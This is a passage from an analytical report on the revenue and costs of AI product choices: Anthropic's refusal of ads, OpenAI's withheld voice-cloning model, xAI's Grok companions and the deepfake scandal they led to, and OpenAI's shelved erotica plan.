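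Some buyers doubt that the ads work. Several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Advertisers often set aside a small budget for experiments, and some of this spending will disappear if it doesn't bring in sales. But the run-rate doubled in less than three months after those complaints, so many advertisers were evidently willing to continue.

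Selling ads might have added less than 1 percent to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Emarketer forecasts that weekly use of Claude among US internet users will be 18 percent of ChatGPT's in 2026. If that ratio held worldwide and Anthropic could sell ads at the same rate per user as ChatGPT, it would make about $360 million to $540 million a year from them.

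This estimate could be too high or too low. Advertisers might pay more to reach Claude's users, many of whom use it for professional work, but a larger share of those users may have subscriptions, which would probably be ad-free. A free version with ads might also have drawn a bigger audience. Unlike video, ads take little extra compute to serve, so most of the lost sales would have been profit. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That loss, from price competition on its main product, is larger than this estimate of a year's advertising revenue.

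If ChatGPT's ads earned ten times as much in a few years, the same calculation would give Anthropic $3.6 billion to $5.4 billion a year, or 5 to 8 percent of its third-quarter pace. Keeping the promise would then be a real sacrifice, especially if sales to businesses had stopped growing.

### Where Anthropic's revenue came from

Anthropic began commercial sales in 2023. The figures below come from its S-1 and amended S-1, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) and the later article on the third quarter.

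| Period | Revenue | Compared with the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 11.9 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | 2.3 times the previous quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | 2.4 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | 1.5 times |

The first half of 2026 brought in $16.286 billion, about 14 times as much as the first half of 2025.

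OpenAI ended 2025 with a revenue run-rate above $20 billion, more than twice the $9 billion that Sacra estimated for Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI has projected for the whole year. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures come from filed results while OpenAI's is a projection, and the two companies may count sales through cloud companies differently. Even so, Anthropic will probably have higher revenue than OpenAI in 2026 without an image generator, video app or ads.

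Businesses supply most of this money, 80 percent of it according to Emarketer. The S-1 instead divides revenue by how customers pay. According to Sacra, customers who pay by usage accounted for 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions for 21 percent. The 79 and 80 percent figures are close partly by coincidence, since many firms buy subscriptions for their staff and some individuals pay for extra usage.

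More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each, as Rijo reports.

A hypothetical example shows how programming can add up to such amounts. A programmer asks Claude to fix a fault in a large piece of software. Claude reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Over many steps, it might read 2 million tokens and write 100,000. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the task costs $10, before any discount for text that Claude reads repeatedly. ChatGPT's ads take about five years to bring in that much from an average user. Five such tasks every working day would cost an employer about $11,000 a year for one programmer, or $1.1 million for 100.

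In February 2026 Claude Code had a revenue run-rate above $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for all of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). That is about 18 percent. Coding's total share was higher, but the exact figure is uncertain, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their programming tools and Claude Code's total excludes those sales. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst for the company's growth. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, a couple of months before OpenAI released a comparable tool.

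Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers giving Claude more work, rather than from the kind of newcomers that image generators have been good at attracting. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900 percent at the end of September, so those customers were spending about nine times as much. Third-quarter revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly 70 percent of current revenue comes from customers Anthropic already had by autumn 2025.

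None of this proves that Anthropic would have grown more slowly with an image generator. It might have grown slightly faster if it could have built one without taking chips or staff from coding. But its slowdown in the third quarter suggests that other factors mattered far more. Mowshowitz, writing before the full results came out, attributes the slowdown to unpopular Claude releases, a strong new OpenAI model and data retention rules that put customers off, and does not mention the lack of an image generator.

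The gaps in Anthropic's product range did not deter investors either. The company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the most any company has raised in one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic can do without ads partly because companies that sell them have invested in it. Google and Amazon, its two largest suppliers of compute, both own stakes in it, and Rijo notes that they run two of the world's biggest advertising businesses.

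### The gap in consumer use

Few ordinary consumers use Claude. Emarketer expected 5.4 percent of US internet users to use it weekly in 2026, against 30 percent for ChatGPT and 21.8 percent for Gemini. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives the same figure for Claude but higher ones for ChatGPT (36.6 percent) and Gemini (27.4 percent), without specifying how often people use them. The higher figures probably include people who use the chatbots less than once a week, so the weekly numbers make a fairer comparison. Either way, ChatGPT has more than five times as many US users as Claude. The Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

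The lack of an image generator only partly explains why Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT came out in 2022, before Anthropic was selling anything, and Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and Android phones. Anthropic also shifted its focus away from chatbots at the end of 2024. Image launches brought both rivals tens of millions of new users in 2025, which must have widened the gap, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many of those people would otherwise have chosen Claude.

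Refusing ads makes the gap harder to close. Anthropic pays for the compute each free user consumes and earns nothing in return unless that person later subscribes or recommends Claude to an employer. OpenAI now earns a little from many of its free users, so it can afford to give them a better service, or to serve more of them, than it could without ads.

People who pay for Claude pay quite a lot. According to Sacra, about 40 million smaller customers, who each spend less than $100,000 a year, supplied 26 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. That comes to about $9.2 billion, or $230 each, close to the price of a year's basic subscription. These customers include small businesses as well as consumers.

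The larger drawback of a small consumer audience may be that Anthropic depends on a limited number of buyers. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But the article also reports that firms are growing uneasy about their AI bills. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Another executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

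Some customers have reasons besides price to leave. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product, according to Sacra. OpenAI could lose business customers too, but it also earns money from consumers and advertisers. Anthropic earns much less from consumers and nothing from advertisers, so a fall in business spending would hurt it more.

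## What did OpenAI give up by withholding its voice-cloning model?

OpenAI probably gave up less than 1 percent of its revenue by keeping Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, off general sale. In March 2024 it had a working model, prices and a launch date, but let only about ten developers try it. It now sells copied voices to selected business customers. ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic speech, has reached $700 million a year in revenue, though much of that comes from products OpenAI also sells.

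### How Voice Engine copies a voice

Voice Engine uses a 15-second recording of someone speaking to read a written text aloud in a close imitation of that person's voice. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and style. To make a new recording, it starts with random noise and refines it until it matches how the person in the sample would say the words.

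OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each speaker, so anyone with access could copy a voice from a clip recorded for some other purpose. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how doctors at Lifespan, a nonprofit health system, used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. A criminal could do the same with a video posted online.

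### From ChatGPT's voices to a limited preview

OpenAI built the first version of Voice Engine in late 2022 and began showing it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. That September it used the model for ChatGPT's voices, and in November it released a text-to-speech service with six preset voices for software developers. Professional actors recorded the samples for both. OpenAI was therefore already earning money from the model when it decided not to let customers copy other voices.

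OpenAI had planned to start selling voice cloning on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI postponed the launch and announced on 29 March that it would preview the model but not release it widely.

OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 developers. A spokesperson told The Japan Times (2024) that about 10 had access at the time of the announcement. OpenAI named five of them as examples: an educational company, a video translation service, a firm that trains community health workers, a maker of communication apps for people who cannot speak, and Lifespan.

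OpenAI's main worry was impersonation, especially in an election year. New Hampshire authorities were already investigating robocalls that had imitated President Joe Biden's voice before the state's primary, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

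OpenAI would release the model broadly only if the service checked that the original speaker had knowingly agreed to the copying and blocked voices too similar to those on a list of prominent people. Partners in the preview had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI monitored their use and put a hidden watermark in the audio to identify its source.

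The Japan Times reports that OpenAI scaled back its plans after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists. BGR suggests that the company may also have wanted to avoid controversy before an election. A shortage of compute probably wasn't the reason, since OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model and was already running it for the preset voices. Caution explains this decision much better than it explains the closure of Sora, though outsiders can't tell how much of that caution was concern for victims and how much was fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

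### What OpenAI sells in late 2026

OpenAI offered only preset voices for more than a year. The text-to-speech models it released in March 2025 had only preset voices, and in May it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited group of partners. By December 2025 it was offering Custom Voices to "eligible customers", who had to apply through its sales staff (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). The announcement described this as broader access, so some customers probably had the service earlier.

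As of late 2026, customers still have to apply for access. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the speaker must record a set sentence of consent, and the voice in the sample must match the one in that recording. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. The consent recording largely meets the first of OpenAI's 2024 conditions. The guide doesn't mention a list of prominent voices, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has met the second.

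Since 16 October 2026, OpenAI has let all developers who pay for its models create an artificial voice by describing it (for instance, as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch), but they may not ask for an imitation of a real person. ChatGPT has nine preset voices and safeguards against impersonation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI has thus delayed voice cloning for some businesses and, so far, declined to sell it to the public.

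In early 2026, OpenAI quietly bought Weights.gg, a start-up with about six employees whose users shared tools for imitating celebrities. But OpenAI has no plans for a similar product, according to anonymous sources cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations*.

### What ElevenLabs earned

ElevenLabs is the best guide to what OpenAI could have earned. According to Sacra's *ElevenLabs*, the company, founded in London in 2022, attracted its first customers by letting people upload a 30-second voice sample and immediately get a copy of the voice. Anyone could try this for free, and heavier users paid for a subscription.

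ElevenLabs had about $90 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly rate of subscriptions and other continuing payments) in October 2024, Asplund estimates in *ElevenLabs at $90M ARR*. The company reported $350 million for the end of 2025 and more than $500 million by May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*. The figure had reached $700 million by late November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, which cites Bloomberg. Investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion in January 2024 and $22 billion in September 2026.

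OpenAI's loss was probably much smaller than the full $700 million, because ElevenLabs also sells transcription, dubbing, music and speech in ready-made voices. Its fastest-growing product is a platform for voice agents, programs that talk with a company's customers, for example to renew an insurance policy or arrange a refund. ElevenLabs (2026) reports that these agents held more than 15 million conversations a week by September, three times as many as in February. An insurer that wants a program to answer its phones usually needs only a ready-made voice.

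OpenAI also competes for this business. It charges developers 5 cents a minute for speech from its GPT-Live-1 model, and Yelp uses the model to take restaurant reservations by phone, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). More than 150 million people a week were talking or dictating to ChatGPT in July 2026. Use of its voice feature has nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out that month, according to company figures in McNeal (2026), *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*.

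Some customers choose ElevenLabs for reasons unrelated to cloning. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, Snell (2026) describes having to replace the voice of an audio newsletter because OpenAI was about to shut down its older speech models. Snell tried several services and picked a ready-made voice from ElevenLabs, even though it would cost dollars a month instead of pennies.

OpenAI had also planned to charge much less than ElevenLabs. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* gives a planned price of about $1 per hour of speech, against $11 per 100,000 characters at ElevenLabs. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, counting spaces, the ElevenLabs price comes to about $6 an hour. OpenAI would have earned about a sixth as much for the same amount of audio, although the low price would probably have attracted more buyers.

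Businesses supply 55 percent of ElevenLabs' revenue, and many of them could now apply for OpenAI's Custom Voices. The other 45 percent, about $315 million a year, is therefore a rough ceiling on what OpenAI is forgoing today, equal to 0.9 percent of the $35 billion in revenue it has projected for 2026. OpenAI would be forgoing that much only if all of these customers wanted cloning and would have chosen OpenAI. If a third of the $315 million depended on cloning and OpenAI could have won half of that third, it would be losing about $50 million a year. Before late 2025, OpenAI was also turning away most businesses, but ElevenLabs' entire revenue was then running at less than 2 percent of OpenAI's.

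Most of the revenue OpenAI gave up would have been profit, because the model is small and costs little to run. Its small size also meant that withholding it freed few chips for other work. But OpenAI avoided some political trouble. Sacra notes that abuse of ElevenLabs' technology has led to Senate inquiries about how ElevenLabs prevents scams.

OpenAI's absence also helped a competitor, a loss that is harder to estimate. Cloning brought ElevenLabs its early customers, and their payments helped it grow into a company that now competes with OpenAI for voice-agent customers. A rival service from OpenAI at a sixth of the price might have slowed that growth in 2024. Investors are discussing a $33 billion valuation for ElevenLabs, 47 times its recurring revenue, so they expect much more growth. But that growth depends mainly on voice agents, and OpenAI can still compete for those customers.

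### Meta's Voicebox and Microsoft's VALL-E 2

Meta and Microsoft also held back voice-cloning models. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and said it could match a speaker's style from a two-second sample. It published a paper and audio examples but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. A year later Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E 2, which they described as the first system to equal human speech on standard tests of copying a voice from a short sample. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it into a product.

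Unlike Voice Engine, neither model had a price or a launch date, so it is even harder to estimate what the two companies gave up. Microsoft also now sells voice copying through its "personal voice" service. According to Microsoft, the service requires a recording in which speakers state their names and agree to a company's use of a synthetic version of their voice. This resembles OpenAI's eventual policy of selling cloning only with proof of consent.

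### Did withholding the model reduce fraud?

Withholding a tool protects few people if criminals can get an equivalent elsewhere. Fortune notes that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning in March 2024. Two of OpenAI's largest rivals have since begun offering it too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, lets customers copy a voice from a clip of up to two minutes, and Google's *Voice replication* describes a similar service for developers who use Gemini.

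Criminals could also afford ElevenLabs' voice cloning. Sacra puts the company's charge at about 16 cents a minute, so a two-minute call in the voice of someone's grandchild would cost about 32 cents. OpenAI had originally planned to give access only to developers it approved, so cancelling that plan can't have kept the model from many fraudsters.

BGR mentions reports that voice cloning was the third-fastest-growing type of scam in 2024. OpenAI's decision evidently didn't stop that growth, but a ranking of scams can't show how much worse the problem would have been if OpenAI had released the model.

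Keeping cloning out of ChatGPT may have done more to prevent casual abuse. Someone who already has the app might copy a friend's voice as a prank, or to humiliate them, but wouldn't bother to look for a specialist service such as ElevenLabs. BGR makes a similar argument and points to the fake pictures people made after ChatGPT's image launch in 2025.

Supporters of the delay can also reply that it gave OpenAI time to add safeguards. OpenAI now has a consent check, and since 31 July 2026 it has watermarked supported GPT-Live audio; a public tool can detect the watermark. These measures make OpenAI's service safer, but a scammer can use another service that has neither. A fraudster could in principle use another company's voice clone to read OpenAI's consent sentence, though they would still have to get past OpenAI's sales staff.

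The delay gave banks little extra time to replace voice checks, because criminals could already copy customers' voices with other companies' products. OpenAI's public warning may have helped banks more than its refusal to sell the model. OpenAI could have given the same warning while selling the model, but the refusal probably made people take the warning more seriously.

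## What have AI companions and sexual content earned and cost the developers that sell them?

AI companions and sexual content probably earned xAI less than $365 million in 2025. Total subscription revenue from its chatbot, Grok, and the social network X rose by that amount, and subscribers also pay for many other features. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has sold such products more openly than any other frontier developer. Two countries have since blocked Grok, regulators on three continents have opened investigations, and victims and US states have sued.

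### How many people want an AI companion?

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gives the most detailed count for a general assistant. Anthropic randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and sorted them with Clio, a program that reports patterns without revealing individual conversations. The company removed requests to write stories, blog posts or fictional dialogue, then kept the conversations in which someone wanted personal advice, coaching, counselling, company, or romantic or sexual role-play. Role-play counted only if the person had sent at least four messages.

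That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 percent of the sample. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of the sample, and romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1 percent, or fewer than 4,500 conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found similarly little companionship in ChatGPT conversations.

These shares understate how much people would use a product built for the purpose. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, and its rules prohibit sexually explicit content, so many people who want either have presumably gone elsewhere. Anthropic warns that platforms designed for companionship may see very different patterns. It also counted conversations rather than hours or people, so an evening spent talking to Claude about loneliness counts the same as a request to convert a recipe to metric.

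Surveys give much higher figures. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the survey can't show whether chatbots made them lonelier or lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. Nearly three-quarters of US teenagers had done so, according to a survey described by Digital Journal.

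The gap between a third and four-fifths probably comes more from how each survey defined a companion than from differences between countries. The most relevant figure for sexual content comes from Autonomy, which found that one in ten young people had had intimate or sexual interactions with an AI companion. None of these surveys measured how many people would pay.

Many people who use AI for company use a general chatbot rather than a dedicated companion app. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users to find and question those who used AI companions, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Among companion users, 31 percent considered their chatbot a friend and 36 percent talked to one daily. In the previous six months, 83 percent had used ChatGPT, 64 percent Gemini and 8 percent Character.AI,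 the best-known dedicated app (Shimabukuro, 2026).

Some of them may have used ChatGPT for company and Gemini for homework, so these percentages don't measure which chatbots people use for company. But two-thirds of companion users had asked for health and lifestyle advice, which any general assistant can give. A developer that refuses to build a companion therefore keeps many of the people who want one, but loses those who insist on a character with a face, a personality and perhaps a willingness to flirt.

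### What xAI earned

xAI added companions to Grok in July 2025. The best known is Ani, an anime character that can hold sexual conversations, as *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) describes. Grok also has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, both with looser limits than its standard settings.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and published its accounts before selling shares to the public that summer. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports $3.2 billion in 2025 revenue for its AI business, which includes X. Subscriptions to X and Grok brought in $365 million more in 2025 than in 2024. SpaceX combines revenue from companions and spicy images with revenue from everything else those subscribers get, including the extra features of a paid X account.

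According to Social Media Today, about 6.3 million people were paying, but 4.4 million of them subscribed to X and only 1.9 million to Grok itself. Grok had about 117 million monthly users, so fewer than 2 percent subscribed to it. Companions were on sale for less than half of 2025. If companions and the spicy modes accounted for a quarter of the $365 million, which is a guess, they earned about $90 million, or 3 percent of the AI business's revenue. The $365 million is a reasonable upper limit unless xAI's other subscriptions shrank, which seems unlikely while Grok was growing.

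Even the upper limit, an extra $365 million, is small compared with what xAI was spending. The AI business had research and development costs of $5.1 billion in 2025, mostly for chips and data centres, and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The extra $365 million would have covered about 7 percent of the research and development costs, before counting the cost of serving the subscribers.

### The Grok image scandal

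In December 2025, X gave all its users tools for generating and editing images with Grok, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People soon found that they could post someone's photo and tell Grok to undress the person in it. They made millions of sexualised images of people who had not consented, mostly women and girls (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images that showed child sexual abuse.

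Harrison Dupré notes that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised a jump in X's user numbers. Grok's safety team, whose job was to prevent such images, had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle mentions.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely in January 2026, while California and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations, SpaceDaily reported. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks. Also in January, Canada, Japan and the European Commission began or widened inquiries, and 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. In February, Ireland's data protection regulator started investigating whether X had broken European privacy law, PBS reported.

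xAI told a Dutch court that it had strengthened its filters on 20 January and limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, PPC Land reports. The company's lawyers denied that Grok still produced such images. But on 9 March, the day xAI sent that denial, the organisation suing it, Offlimits, was still able to make a sexualised video of a real person, according to Tech Policy Press. The judge ordered Grok to stop creating nude images of people without their consent and set a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobedience, up to €10 million, as reported in The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*.

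Explicit images were still on the platform in June, after that order, according to an investigation described in International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In July British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

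SpaceX's AI subsidiary told the Associated Press that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened protections. The states argue that the weak safeguards were deliberate. Virginia's attorney general accuses the company in a complaint of removing standard protections to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

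### What the scandal has cost so far

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is more than the year's rise in subscription revenue, but the reserve also covers other disputes, and SpaceX might eventually pay more or less.

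The AI business's legal costs were $33 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That quarter included the worst weeks of the scandal, but also xAI's merger with SpaceX and preparations for the share sale, which would have required legal work anyway.

Regulators could still impose much larger penalties than the Dutch court's €10 million. The EU's Digital Services Act, the law behind the Commission's investigation, allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $190 million if the Commission counted only the AI business, or $1.1 billion if it counted all of SpaceX. The Commission may accept promises from the company instead of fining it, or impose a fine well below the maximum.

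X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. SpaceX attributes this to rebuilding its advertising system, which briefly disrupted sales. Some advertisers may also have left because of the images, but the accounts don't separate the two effects.

Meanwhile, subscription revenue rose by $177 million, so the scandal did not drive away paying customers on a large scale. It may even have brought some in, because anyone who wanted to make images through Grok's account on X now had to subscribe. But price changes, new Grok models and new features over the year could equally explain the rise.

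xAI could have sold sexual images of invented adults while blocking edits to photos of real people, and it might then have avoided most of the investigations. Much of this cost therefore comes from poor safeguards, and a more careful seller of erotica would probably have lost less money. It would also have needed reliable filters and age checks, which cost money and put some customers off. SpaceX concedes in its filing that xAI's less restricted modes raise the risk of exploitative images, lawsuits and limits on where it can sell.

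### Character.AI, Replika and Meta

Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters or imitations of famous ones, is a better guide to what companions earn by themselves. In autumn 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users, and its chief executive expected revenue to reach an annual rate of about $50 million by the end of the year, CNBC reported. That is about $2.50 a year per monthly user, close to what OpenAI's advertising brings in per weekly user.

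Character.AI's legal trouble came from conversations with children. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. Other families filed similar suits. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

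Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. The company said they made up less than a tenth of its users, and teenagers seldom have much money, so the ban probably cost it only a few million dollars a year at first. It may lose more later if teenagers get used to another chatbot and stay with it as adults.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. Luka then removed the erotic role-play it had been selling. Many users had formed romantic attachments to their companions and were distraught. Within weeks, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Luka does not publish its revenue, so outsiders can't compare the fine with what it earned from erotica.

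Meta offers AI characters inside Instagram and its messaging apps. It has little need to charge for them because it earns advertising income from the time people spend there. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had let Meta's chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it worked on a new version. The US Federal Trade Commission is asking xAI and other large technology companies how they test chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

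### What Microsoft and Anthropic gave up

Shortly after OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it planned to allow erotica in ChatGPT, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told a conference that Microsoft would not offer such a service. The refusal was consistent with an essay he had published that August, which argued against building AI that seems to be conscious. It also suited Microsoft's business, because the company sells mainly to employers, few of whom want a flirtatious assistant in workplace software.

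Declining such products has not kept people who use AI for company away from Microsoft. In the Elon University survey, 34 percent of companion users had used Microsoft's Copilot, about four times the share that had used Character.AI. They may have used it for work rather than company, since it comes with Microsoft's office programs.

Anthropic's refusal is older, and it is stricter because it covers sexually explicit content generally as well as romantic role-play. In its 2025 study, the company said it wanted to avoid business incentives that lead a developer's AI to exploit people's emotions for engagement or revenue, and it later made a similar case against advertising. A companion sold by subscription creates such an incentive directly, because a user who feels attached is less likely to cancel.

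Neither company can have lost much. Even if Anthropic had earned the full $365 million by which subscription revenue at X and Grok grew, that would have added less than 1 percent to the roughly $50 billion it is likely to take in during 2026. Anthropic earns $365 million in two days at its third-quarter pace. A business the size of Character.AI would add 0.1 percent to its 2026 revenue.

These comparisons leave out the users a companion might bring to a developer's other products, as image generators did for OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has few consumer users and might have gained some this way. But about 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses, and a scandal like Grok's could have driven some of them away. Losing 1 percent of its business revenue would have cost Anthropic about $400 million, more than companions could plausibly have earned it.

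### Did these products help xAI keep up?

xAI's position at the frontier did not visibly improve. By May 2026 customers still generally preferred models from competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026). SpaceX acknowledges in its filing that it has few customers for its AI products compared with some rivals. In the first quarter X and xAI together earned $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out.

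This doesn't show that companions and sexual content held xAI back. xAI may well have turned to them because it was already behind, since a developer that is losing programmers and businesses to its rivals has more reason to sell what they won't. Virginia assumes as much in referring to a "lagging product." Nobody can know how Grok would have done without Ani or the spicy modes, and it might have had even fewer users.

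Revenue from SpaceX's AI business jumped to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, but $1.6 billion of that came from renting out computing power, according to SiliconANGLE. The remaining $960 million was about 30 percent more than the whole AI business had brought in a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster, mainly because of coding.

SpaceX has since put far more money into coding than companions could have brought in. During the same quarter, it agreed to buy the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the customers renting SpaceX's computing power, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029. One month of those payments is more than three times the growth in X's and Grok's subscription revenue in all of 2025.

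## Why did OpenAI announce erotica for adults and then shelve it?

OpenAI probably announced erotica for adults because it wanted more users and income, and because it had come to see its own rules as too strict. Sam Altman promised a launch in December 2025, but OpenAI missed that date and then postponed the launch again. In March 2026, five months after the announcement, it put the project on hold indefinitely when investors objected that the product would bring in too little money to justify the risks. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

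### The rules before the announcement

For its first three years, ChatGPT refused most requests for sexual content. In May 2024, OpenAI released a draft of the rules for how its models should behave. In one example, the model refused to write a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, but OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, said that OpenAI was not trying to create AI porn and that sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people) were out of the question, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024).

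OpenAI relaxed the rules a little in February 2025. The new version of its *Model Spec* (2025) absolutely prohibited only sexual content involving minors. It let models write about sex in suitable contexts, such as science, history or fiction, and translate or edit explicit text that a user supplied. If asked for the story on the train, a model could now refuse or write it without explicit detail, but an explicit version still broke the rules.

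OpenAI added that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was looking for a way to provide one. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), a post published the same day, OpenAI defended the new rules as a matter of intellectual freedom, but it discussed political and cultural topics rather than sex.

OpenAI was considering erotica more than a year before xAI began selling its flirtatious companion, Ani, in July 2025. Competition from xAI may have affected the timing of the plan, but the idea didn't start there.

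### Altman's remark about a "sexbot avatar"

In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. Altman replied that OpenAI could do many things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but would conflict with its long-term aim of serving its users, and that it was sometimes tempted. When Abram asked for an example, Altman said, "Well, we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet," according to a transcript from The Singju Post. Abram remarked that such a feature would probably get people to spend more time in ChatGPT, and Altman said that apparently it did.

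404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* notes that Altman took five seconds to think of the example. His answer was hardly a considered policy statement, and the word "yet" left room for him to change his mind. He was firmer at a dinner with reporters that month. When asked about people who form relationships with chatbots, he predicted that some companies would make anime sex bots and said "you will not see us do that", PC Gamer reports.

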